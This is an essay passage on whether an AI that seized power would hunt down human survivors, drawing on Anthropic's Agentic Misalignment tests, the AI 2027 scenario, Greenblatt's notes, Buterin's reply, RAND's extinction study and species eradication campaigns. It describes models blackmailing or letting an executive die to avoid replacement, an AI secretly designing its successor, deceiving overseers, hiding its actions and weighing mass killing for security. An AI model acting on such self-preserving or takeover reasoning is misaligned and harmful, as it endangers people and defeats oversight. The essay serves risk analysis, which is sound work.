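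Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether 16 leading models from several developers would harm a person who threatened to replace them. The models had access to email at fictional companies. In one test, a model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent. In a more extreme test, the executive was stuck in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. The researchers called this second setup extremely contrived. They had left the models few other ways to act, had put the useful facts unusually close together, and knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed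 far more often when it said it thought the situation was real (55 percent) than when it said it thought it was a test (about 7 percent). Anthropic reported almost no such behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but that model was also better at noticing tests, so the improvement is hard to interpret. The experiment shows that a model can choose to let a person die because he threatens it, but it provides little evidence about how an AI that had already won would treat strangers on an island.

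### What survivors would need to build one

To build a superintelligence, survivors would need chips, electricity, skilled people and either a trained model or the means to train one.

Chips are the hardest to replace. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Survivors could not rebuild that supply chain in a lifetime. They would have to salvage chips from data centres, offices and gaming computers, and those would wear out.

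Suppose that training a powerful model took 25,000 chips running for 100 days, or 2.5 million chip-days. A refuge with 100 working chips would need about 68 years to do the same computing, and it would need around 100 kilowatts the whole time, as much as a large diesel generator produces. A method that was ten times more efficient would cut the time to under seven years, which is close to feasible if the chips lasted. But only a few people might find such a method, and most of them live near the AI companies, in cities that a takeover would probably hit early.

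Survivors could start from a saved model instead of building an AI from nothing. Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, and anyone can download these open-weight models and keep them on a hard drive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. Someone with a saved copy and a few working machines could therefore have a system almost as capable as the best one on sale shortly before the disaster.

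The four-month gap is between products, though, and the AI that took over might be well ahead of anything its developer had released. It would also keep improving while the copy on the hard drive stayed the same. The saved model would be most useful as a research assistant, helping a small team build something better with the chips they had. But survivors would know no more than before about how to give an AI the goals they wanted, which is the problem that led to the takeover. A saved model might even side with the AI that had won. This would be bad for the survivors, but it would not reassure the first AI much, because an AI that was not on humanity's side could still be a rival.

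An AI that wanted to stop survivors from building a rival would do best to concentrate on chips, because copies of model files could be on hard drives anywhere but are useless without chips to run them. It could destroy the chip factories and large data centres in an afternoon, assuming it no longer needed them or had built its own. That would leave millions of ordinary computers in homes and storerooms. Soares's warning about subversion applies most strongly to these, since a hundred chips in a basement are far easier to hide than a steelworks. Killing everyone might look simpler than searching every basement. Waiting could also work, because survivors couldn't replace chips that failed, and most of the salvaged ones would fail within a few decades.

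If that is right, the risk from survivors would be highest soon after the takeover, then fall for a long time as the old computers broke down, and rise again only if people rebuilt industry.

### Preparations that make people a target

The resources that help a group survive are often the same ones that would help it build an AI. A refuge with its own power supply, workshops, engineers and a digital library is more likely to get through a bad decade than a group without them. To the existing AI, the same refuge has electricity, skilled people and storage for model files, which could be used to build a rival.

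A rise in *r* can therefore do more than cancel the gain from a rise in *s*. If preparation raised *s* from 0.2 to 0.6 by putting people in well-equipped bunkers, and *r* rose from 0.3 to 0.8 as a result (invented numbers again), the chance of survival would fall:

- Without preparation: 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14
- With preparation: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12

With these numbers the preparations help only if *r* stays below about 0.77.

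Different preparations would affect *r* very differently. Growing seaweed takes ropes and boats, and learning to do it makes nobody more likely to build a superintelligence. Making protein from natural gas takes wells, reactors, a steady power supply and engineers. After a takeover, the gas plant would be easier to see than a seaweed farm, and its operators would look more like people who could run a data centre. A nuclear submarine is an even clearer case. It can keep a crew alive underwater for months, but it may also be carrying the weapons that Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to want out of human hands.

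Splitting one refuge of 10,000 people into 200 villages has the opposite effect. Each group is less capable of building anything, so *p* falls, and the AI has 200 places to find, so *K* rises. The villages would be poorer and more exposed to bad harvests, and some would die out when a large refuge could have saved their people. Whether dispersal is worthwhile depends on which danger is greater, and nobody planning a refuge today can know that.

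None of this helps if the AI does not distinguish between groups. It might release something lethal everywhere because using a single method takes less effort than making 200 separate decisions, or because it can't rule out that one of the villages is a disguised bunker. Then *r* would be the same for fishermen and engineers, and near 1 for both, so preparation would neither make people a target nor help them much.

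## The AI 2027 scenario, where survivors are hunted down

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story of an AI takeover, forecasts the arrival of superintelligence month by month and has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the "race" ending, an AI with no remaining rival sends drones to kill the last people alive. The team, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The dates matter little here, because this section is about what the AI does after it has won.

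### The race ending

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its system Agent-4 is working against it. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. It secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and eliminating potential threats.

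In December 2027 Agent-5 could perhaps seize power openly, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself useful instead, and officials come to rely on its advice. By the end of 2028 AI-run industrial zones in the US and China are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, neither of which has the goals its makers intended, arrange for both to be replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the public believes will serve both countries. By then everyone knows that people would lose if Consensus-1 turned on them, but it keeps waiting because its chance of success rises as it gains power.

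By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into human-controlled areas, and for about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds people "too much of an impediment". In mid-2030 it kills most of them within hours with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035 data centres and laboratories cover the Earth.

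### Obstruction does not explain the submarines

The stated motive for the killing is that people are in the way. AI 2027 never suggests that survivors might build a second superintelligence, and it states that Consensus-1 has no rival. The best-known story of survivors being killed on purpose therefore does not visibly rely on the argument that an AI would kill them to prevent a rival.

Humans being in the way explains why the AI would clear cities and farmland. It doesn't explain well why the AI would send drones after survivors, because a submarine crew takes up no land and a bunker takes up very little. The AI's industry had built around whole cities for three months, so it could have built around the survivors too.

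AI 2027 gives no separate reason for the hunt, but two guesses fit the story. Consensus-1 may have inherited Agent-5's goal of eliminating potential threats and killed the last survivors because they posed a risk, however small. Or it may have killed them because the drones were already flying and a few thousand more deaths took almost no effort. The second guess is much more fragile, since even a slight reason to spare people would have outweighed the small convenience of killing them.

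The hunt may have made little difference to its victims in the long run. Without the drones, survivors would have come out onto a planet that Consensus-1 was about to rebuild completely. By the scenario's dates, the drones shortened their lives by about five years, or more if they could have lived underground with their own energy supply.

### Whether the AI needed to kill anyone

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on takeover deaths, thinks that killing people at the end of *AI 2027* made almost no difference to the AI's hold on power. He argues that mass killing at any earlier point would have made the outcome less predictable and risked a stronger human response, while the AI could simply keep gaining power.

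Greenblatt compares AI takeovers with human coups, which he finds surprisingly bloodless, often because bloodshed would hurt the plotters. Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign buyers for their exports, and that an AI would need neither. Greenblatt had already granted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a coup leader. His argument about provocation survives the objection, because an AI that people could still fight has a reason not to start the fight early, whether or not it wants subjects.

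Greenblatt also considered the "marginal returns to death," asking whether killing 90 percent of people rather than 30 percent would improve the AI's odds. The first killings might destroy armies, governments and laboratories, but killing the last fishing villages would add very little, so an AI that killed only for advantage might stop well short of everyone. His estimates fit this. Leaving aside cases where industry causes extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

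None of this answers the obstruction motive. An AI can be perfectly secure and still want the land.

### Buterin's case for armouring everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet by 2029 the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing. He argued that a world that could develop those could also protect itself against disease.

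Much of the technology is already under development. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light clean the air in buildings. With passive tests, people could learn within hours that they were infected, and continuous genetic sequencing could detect an unfamiliar virus in the environment before it had spread far. Buterin roughly estimates that better air would cut transmission fourfold, that people learning at once that they should isolate would cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system would cut it by a further factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. That holds at the upper end of his range but not at the lower, because one measles case in a population without immunity infects roughly 12 to 18 others, and a tenfold cut would still leave each case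 infecting more than one.

He did not claim that people would win cleanly. A full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he said his points about disease did not cover small killer drones, though he thought drones could not deliver a sudden, clean victory. His more modest claim is that an AI already in a powerful position has a good reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part.

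This is a different kind of adaptability from a bunker. A bunker keeps a few people alive after everyone else has died, and in *AI 2027* the drones then find them. Clean air in ordinary buildings would leave a large population alive where it already lives, with working towns and perhaps working armies. Suppose robot output went on doubling every year after 2028. The zones would have made about 30 million robots by mid-2030. If one person in 10,000 outlived the first attack, there would be nearly 40 robots for each survivor. If half of humanity did, there would be about 130 survivors for each robot. (Drones could be far more numerous than robots, so the ratios show only how much depends on the first wave.)

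Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities outside the leading AI's control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over any central system built for hunting.

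### The authors' answer

Kokotajlo replied in July 2025 in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepting part of the criticism. He thought real events would be much less clean than the story, which he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep short and simple. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike, and he agreed that countermeasures might prevent a total knockout. But he did not think they would win the war. Even if France kept its power grid safe from hackers, it would still have to defeat an army built by the world's two largest economies.

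Kokotajlo's main objection was that Buterin's defences need a second powerful AI on humanity's side, and there is none in the scenario's race ending. Nobody in it learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and Kokotajlo imagines that the leading companies and their AIs have absorbed or squashed their competitors by 2029. The misaligned AIs would then control the development of the filters and sensors. They could fund many impressive defence projects and quietly leave out the ones that would work.

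Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested having human experts independently list the most promising defences. If the AI had missed a very good one, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that people who already trusted the AI would ever agree on what such a gap meant. He also feared that an aligned AI six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson was less worried, because building physical infrastructure takes years and a six-month lag might not matter much.

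Buterin and Kokotajlo agree more than it first appears. Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. *AI 2027* describes such a world, and Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines would leave more room for defences. They disagree about how likely such a lead is, and neither has much evidence to settle it.

### How strength changes the motive and the means

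The dispute over *AI 2027* depends on how strong the AI is when it decides whether to kill people. Let *w* be its chance of lasting control if it leaves people alone for now, and *a* its chance if it attacks. Its security gain from killing is *a* − *w*, which is at most 1 − *w*. The numbers below are invented.

| | *w* | *a* | Security gain from killing | Chance that nobody survives the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
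| Undetected AI in its maker's data centre | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | almost none |
| AI with its own robots, in open conflict with people | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dominant AI | 0.9999 | 0.99995 | +0.00005 | 0.99 |

The AI in open conflict has by far the most to gain from mass killing but would probably fail to kill everyone. The dominant AI could kill everyone but would gain almost no security from it. Redwood Research similarly expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people because it would otherwise struggle to secure a takeover. The undetected AI is an exception to this pattern. It is the weakest of the three, but attacking would ruin its prospects. Greenblatt makes this point about the earlier stages of *AI 2027*.

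One commenter on his notes thought this too hopeful. The commenter argued that mass death would benefit almost any misaligned AI that was not powerful enough to ignore humanity, because people might launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competitor. Once there were enough robots to keep things running, killing people early would make the rest of the plan simpler. Extinction during a takeover would be avoidable only if a single AI became overwhelmingly strong very quickly, which Greenblatt and others think unlikely.

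The commenter is right that the gain could be positive for any AI with *w* below 1, but whether it is depends on how well the AI can wait. Agent-5 could wait because officials trusted it and its position improved every month. For an AI that investigators had just exposed, or that its makers were about to replace, *w* would fall with each month of delay, so it might attack even with poor odds. Gradual progress in AI could therefore produce either a trusted system that has no need to kill anyone or a threatened one that does.

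As an AI grows stronger, it has less to fear from people, but its industry also grows and needs more of the land they live on. Consensus-1 kills people when doing so adds least to its security and it most needs the space.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, an equally indifferent AI kills nobody. The Chinese system DeepCent-2 doesn't care much what happens to Earth or its people, but it faces a stronger American AI that is on its makers' side. The two agree that DeepCent-2 will take a minority share of the resources in space and leave Earth to the American AI. People survive because another power protects them, not because they can endure hardship.

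### When hiding would help

Hiding would help most against the AI in the middle row. It kills to win a war, so it would first target armies, governments and cities, and would have few machines to spare for searching remote coasts. Groups that had stored food and clean air and stayed out of the fighting might well outlast this phase. In *AI 2027* the phase would be short. People probably lose any real chance of keeping control after December 2027 and are hopelessly outmatched by late 2029, so a refuge would need supplies for about two years.

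Hiding from a dominant AI helps only if the AI doesn't bother to look. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thought it might not. He wrote that people who stayed underground for decades would be no problem, because they could not build anything comparable to the AI's technology without being noticed. By that reasoning the drones were unnecessary, and a quiet bunker might last. But its occupants would have to stay quiet permanently, and they would still need air, water and heat from a planet whose surface the AI was rebuilding. A group that went underground at the start of 2028 and escaped every drone would have about seven years before data centres and laboratories covered the land above it.

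## RAND's test of whether AI could kill everyone

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon that RAND published in May 2025, examines whether an AI really could. They judged that it would be very hard, but they couldn't rule it out. In two of their three scenarios, the initial attack leaves survivors, so extinction would take something more.

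### A hypothesis meant to be broken

The three researchers tried to refute their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and scattered. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American, the team put aside its doubts about AI and examined three dangers already seen as possible causes of extinction: nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, but not whether it would try.

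This test can refute the hypothesis much more easily than it can support it. Even if all three scenarios had failed, an AI might have used a fourth. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis somewhat harder to refute, since a scenario that would probably kill everyone might not meet that standard.

Confidence in human resilience at RAND predated the 2025 test. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reported on an earlier panel where RAND researchers disagreed about AI. Nidhi Kalra, who worked with Lathrop on the AI part of RAND's 2024 catastrophe assessment, called people "an incredibly resilient species" and did not think AI was an irreversible threat at the time. Her colleague Benjamin Boudreaux thought AI did threaten humanity's future, both through extinction and in other ways that the 2025 test did not examine.

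### Nuclear war leaves too many people

The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI could fire every one, Vermeer's team expects some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter, a long period of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause. If the warheads were spread evenly over Earth's land, there would be one for about every 12,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Jamaica (own arithmetic). The arsenals are also too small to irradiate all usable farmland.

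The team's other comparison, between nuclear war and the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, is weaker. A nuclear war would raise less ash, but nobody knows whether killing everyone would take as much ash as the meteor raised. The small mammals that survived the meteor needed very little food. People need far more, though they can store food and produce some without sunlight.

Part of the nuclear finding may not last. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the RAND researchers thought AI could not cause a nuclear launch "at present" because command systems have strict safeguards. They expected that to change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorized access. The number of warheads would still limit the damage, but arsenals could grow. They held about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and an AI with its own factories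 could presumably build more.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of dozens of experts, is more pessimistic. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission gave two of its 17 threats, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, "extinction potential" this century, though the journal's editorial called the likelihood of both low. The commission's nuclear argument rests on famine in every region, even those far from the fighting. RAND's researchers were looking for a way that every last person would die, and a famine in every country could still leave millions alive. But RAND's 2025 finding was not entirely a fresh opinion, because its 2024 assessment already had a section headed "Nuclear War Is Unlikely to Pose a Risk of Human Extinction", and Moon had worked on the nuclear part of that assessment.

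Existential Risk Observatory noticed that the report rules out extinction only from a *single* nuclear winter. The survivors would also have to live through whatever came next. Vermeer's article treats a few thousand survivors as enough to revive the species, but he and his co-authors were more cautious in the report, in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. They thought the risk of extinction could be high even with a viable population left, because a much smaller humanity would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Both statements can be true, because a few thousand people are enough to raise another generation but might all die in one bad decade. If an AI were still around, it could also cause that next catastrophe.

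### Disease, and the people it never reaches

Vermeer's team did consider a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but only barely. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 820,000 alive. One that killed 99.9999 percent would still leave about 8,200, which is more than Vermeer thinks the species needs to recover.

But those 820,000 people might be too scattered to function as a population. If deaths were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and an island of 2,000 would have an 82 percent chance of having none. Most survivors would be alone in towns and cities full of dead people, and few would know how to farm or fish.

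Isolation would leave survivors much better off. Suppose a disease killed everyone who caught it, but one person in a thousand lived somewhere it never reached. About eight million people would be left, ten times as many as in the first case, and they would live in intact communities with their boats, wells and midwives. Vermeer thinks a disease could probably be engineered to kill almost everyone it infected. He thinks the main limitation is that communities would inevitably cut themselves off, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them in some other way.

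To cut itself off, a community needs warning more than special foods or bunkers. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report on exercises about an AI-aided viral threat, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed that governments improve their biological surveillance and early-warning systems. A few weeks' notice could let an island close its harbour before the virus arrived.

To kill everyone, the AI would have to follow the epidemic with a campaign against the communities that had isolated themselves, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon made an explicit requirement for extinction. In the formula *s* × (1 − *r*), isolation pushes *s* close to 1, and extinction then depends almost entirely on *r*, the chance of removal. The pandemic scenario leads to extinction only if the AI hunts down survivors, so it doesn't refute the claim that an AI would do so.

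The epidemic might also disable the AI before it could finish the campaign. RAND's researchers expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would "almost certainly shut down". An AI would need robots that could repair its power stations and also reach remote settlements. Existential Risk Observatory objected that the AI could simply hire or persuade people to do the work. Those people might be enough to start an attack, but they would be much less help afterwards because they could catch the disease too. The Los Angeles Times noted that RAND pictured people, not an autonomous AI, overseeing and carrying out the attack, and a group of people would find it even harder to reach the survivors than an AI with robots would. RAND's researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out either.

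### Heat that leaves nowhere to go

Vermeer's team did not count ordinary climate change as an extinction threat, even with an AI speeding it up, because people would look for new places to live, at the poles if they had to. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave no part of Earth habitable.

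In this scenario the AI would not need to act again, because the heat would reach the islands and the poles as well. People in cooled shelters might last as long as their equipment did, but the gases would outlast the equipment by centuries, so adaptability would only delay the deaths. RAND's researchers called the scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute to it.

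People could see deliberate heating coming because it would take a very large chemical industry, and governments could shut the plants down. The researchers therefore thought that an AI would have to hide its actions, its intent and the effects until it was too late. People's best response is to notice and close the plants early, which would keep them safe. If they had lost the power to do that, they could do little except prolong their time in shelters.

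The report also acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine methods, in which case no single method would have to kill nearly everyone. The finding that nuclear war or a pandemic alone would leave survivors is therefore less reassuring, because it is weak evidence that anyone would survive one followed by the other.

### Four requirements, before and after a takeover

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction if it lacked any one of four things. Existential Risk Observatory mainly objects that the researchers skipped a step. It argues that a powerful AI would take control first and could then kill people by any means and at any pace. Checking the four requirements against that objection shows how much of the difficulty depends on people still being in charge.

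| What the AI would need | While people are in charge | After a completed takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Needed | Needed, unless people die as a side effect |
| Control of key physical systems | People guard them | The AI already has it |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Needed until nobody can stop it | No longer needed |
| The ability to run without people | Lacking today | Depends on how good its robots are |

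Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. In September 2026, Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It added that some agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously. These abilities largely match the middle rows of the table, and a takeover would probably also require most of them.

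After a takeover by an AI with capable robots, the main requirement on RAND's list left to meet would be the first, the aim of killing everyone. An indifferent AI would not start with that aim, but it could adopt it without hatred, as a means to something else. For instance, it might decide that any living person could one day help build a rival.

An AI that killed only for security might stop well short of killing everyone, and RAND's findings suggest that the remaining survivors would be both the hardest to reach and the least dangerous. The analysis is some evidence that killing everyone would be harder than killing most people, though the difference would shrink as the AI grew stronger.

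### What Rotterdam shows

Existential Risk Observatory cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 to support its criticism. The bombing killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.01 percent of the population, equivalent to roughly a million people worldwide today. This ratio leaves out the soldiers who had died in the fighting before the bombing, and one small country facing a much larger army is a poor model of the whole world. But the Observatory is right that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does.

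What happened next in the Netherlands bears more directly on survivors. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, whom they meant to kill, while most other Dutch people lived through the war. Once the occupiers had control, who died depended largely on what they wanted. Some of the people they hunted survived by hiding, usually because others fed and sheltered them, but survivors of an AI takeover might have nobody to do that.

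Existential Risk Observatory also asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known methods, and thought the RAND team was trying to guess the plans of something vastly smarter than itself. A reader defended the study in a comment on the article, arguing that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow scope, and that the critics should offer a counterexample because even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools. Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI in control could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group make weapons to use against everyone. The reader has a point about method, since researchers can't test a danger that nobody can describe. But the argument is weaker as a reason to feel safe, because Vermeer's hypothesis was about what people can describe, and people may be bad at describing what a superintelligence could do.

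Greater intelligence would also weaken some of RAND's obstacles much more than others. Better planning might let an AI deceive inspectors, hide a factory and find isolated villages, but no amount of intelligence would make the existing 12,000 warheads cover Earth's land. In his article, Vermeer mentions superintelligence, and the novel technology it might use, only as something other people assert. The study's best evidence is therefore about an AI that is capable, but not vastly more capable than people, working against governments that still function.

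### Extinction that nobody aims at

Vermeer's statement that none of the scenarios could happen by accident often reassures readers. It does follow from the scenarios as his team described them. For the heating scenario, the team reasoned that production on such a scale would have to be hidden from human observers, but an AI has to hide its work only from observers who could stop it.

Even if nobody could release that much gas deliberately, an industry might release it as waste. At a million tonnes a year, releasing 300 megatons would take 300 years, but if the yearly amount doubled every year, it would take a little over eight. These rates are invented, and nobody knows whether an AI's factories would use such gases. None of RAND's three scenarios includes an AI-run economy that keeps growing, so the study is not evidence against extinction as a side effect, which Soares and MIRI describe.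 It is reasonable evidence that an AI would not kill everyone by accident while people still ran the world.

Vermeer's recommendations fit that earlier stage. He opposes halting AI development because people care a lot about its benefits. He would rather cut the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and pay for AI safety research. The first three would make people harder to kill while governments still work, but an AI that had taken over could build its own weapons and ignore the restrictions. Only the safety research addresses whether an AI takes over, or what its goals would be if it did. Existential Risk Observatory complained that RAND endorsed such research mostly where it would be useful for other reasons.

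Governments may not do much more than that soon. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), another RAND study, reported a low perceived likelihood that the US federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. It suggested concentrating on steps that can go ahead without comprehensive federal action.

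Moon has since helped develop a different way of assessing the danger. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Ecologists have long studied how one species can displace another without attacking it, by taking the food or space that both need. This is closer to the threat people would face from an indifferent AI than a count of warheads is, because a species can be displaced even if it is numerous, widespread and adaptable, and even if its competitor has no aim concerning it.

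## How people have wiped out, or failed to wipe out, other species

People have displaced many other species, usually without attacking them, and both sides of the argument about AI cite that record. Optimists point out that there are still plenty of cows and horses. Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that cows survive because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow, and that laboratory-grown meat might change this. Cars and tractors took over most of the work horses did, and the number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Soares thinks the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around.

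*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that experts who are very worried about AI start from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. These experts disagreed with a group of sceptical forecasters about, among other things, whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Campaigns against goats, rats and coyotes provide some of the only practical evidence on how hard it is to kill the last members of a species.

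### Extinctions that nobody planned

The economist Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathered estimates of what people have done to other animals. Half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, shortly after people arrived. In the Americas and Australia, where people appeared suddenly, the loss was 62 to 80 percent, against 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. One likely reason for the gap is that large animals in Africa and Eurasia had lived alongside early humans while those humans were still learning to hunt. (Researchers still dispute how much a changing climate contributed.)

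The hunters killed each mammoth on purpose, but they did it for meat and were not trying to wipe out the species. This is closer to Soares's argument that an AI would use living things for their energy than to deliberate removal.

Other species died out because of animals that people brought with them. Feral cats are directly responsible for a large percentage of global extinctions, particularly on islands, according to Tershy, Donlan and colleagues in *A Review of Feral Cat Eradication on Islands*. Freitas-Groff estimates from earlier research that each predatory mammal introduced to an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and that introduced plant-eaters do not raise it.

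Hunting, habitat loss and introduced animals often harmed the same species together, so it is hard to give the exact share of extinctions each caused. Campaigns to eliminate a species probably account for few extinctions. One of the better-known cases is the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator for which Tasmania's government paid bounties, though disease and habitat loss may have contributed to its extinction.

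Large numbers have not always protected a species. The Rocky Mountain locust ranged over half a continent and formed swarms of perhaps trillions in the 1870s. It was extinct about 30 years later, probably because farmers had ploughed the few river valleys where it bred. People can live in a much wider range of conditions, which is the best argument for their adaptability, but they all need breathable air and a bearable temperature.

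### The last thousand goats

Sailors and settlers brought goats to the Galápagos Islands, and the goats stripped the plants that native animals needed. Project Isabela, run by the national park and the Charles Darwin Foundation, removed more than 140,000 goats for $10.5 million. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) describes how hunters removed them.

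A team killed 79,579 goats on Santiago Island in four and a half years, mostly on foot with dogs, for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 took a third of the time and $2 million, or about $2,000 per goat, compared with $52 for each of the others (own arithmetic). The very last goats cost more than $10,000 each. The team then spent another $467,064 to make sure that none were left (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009, *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos*).

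Goats are sociable, and the hunters used this to find the last ones. They caught some goats, fitted them with radio collars and released them. These "Judas goats" joined other goats, and the hunters followed the signal and shot their companions. The most effective were sterilised females put into prolonged heat, which attracted the remaining males. On Isabela, a much larger island, helicopter crews first shot 55,657 goats. The team then released more than 700 Judas goats and checked on them 5,470 times over 465 days, shooting 3,439 wild goats found with them. The Isabela campaign cost $9 per hectare, compared with $110 on Santiago.

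Without such methods, hunters often fail to find and remove the last survivors, which *Feral goat eradications on islands* gives as a common reason for unsuccessful campaigns. But on Santiago the park removed even the last goats despite the high cost, because it wanted none left and could pay. The rising cost of killing each remaining animal protects the last few only if the hunter would accept leaving them alive.

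Some goats came back because fishermen and boat crews put them on the islands at least 12 times after 1990, for food or to pressure the park over fishing permits. In 2011 goats still lived on three islands, all inhabited by people. People hiding from an AI might not have this kind of outside help.

### Poison for every rat at once

Rats had eaten most of the birds on South Georgia, a cold island in the South Atlantic. A British charity set out to kill every rat, and Martin and Richardson (2017), in *Rodent eradication scaled up*, explain that this aim ruled out methods meant only to keep numbers down. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters spread poisoned pellets, each usually enough to kill a rat, over all the ground where rats or mice lived, from the coast to the mountains. Workers laid more by hand inside abandoned whaling stations.

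Helicopters spread bait over 108,723 hectares of South Georgia to kill its introduced rodents. Searchers later spent six months there with 4,600 detection devices and three trained dogs and found no sign of a rodent (Cooper 2018, *South Georgia (Islas Georgias del Sur) declared free of introduced rodents*). According to the British Pest Control Association, the project used more than 300 tonnes of bait, the dogs covered 2,420 kilometres, and the budget was £10 million.

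Unlike the goat hunters, the poisoners did not have to find the animals. Their costs depended on the area they covered, so the last rat cost no more to kill than the first. A hiding place protected a rat only if no bait reached it or the rat did not eat the bait. An AI that hunted survivors one by one would need more effort for each as fewer remained, much as the hunters did on Santiago, but an AI that poisoned the air or heated the planet would not.

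Baiting can still fail. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* lists an unsuccessful campaign against Pacific rats on Henderson Island, which is about one twenty-fifth the size of the area baited on South Georgia.

### Why there are still coyotes

Wildlife Services, a branch of the US Department of Agriculture, kills coyotes mainly to protect livestock. In 2016 it killed 76,963 adults, as well as pups in 430 dens, according to Common Dreams (2017). Figures in Project Coyote's *Wildlife Services 2023 Killing Report* (2024) add up to 66,836 for 2023, about half of them shot from aircraft. States and private hunters kill more, and the Utah Division of Wildlife Resources (2025) was still recording coyotes that hunters had handed in for a bounty.

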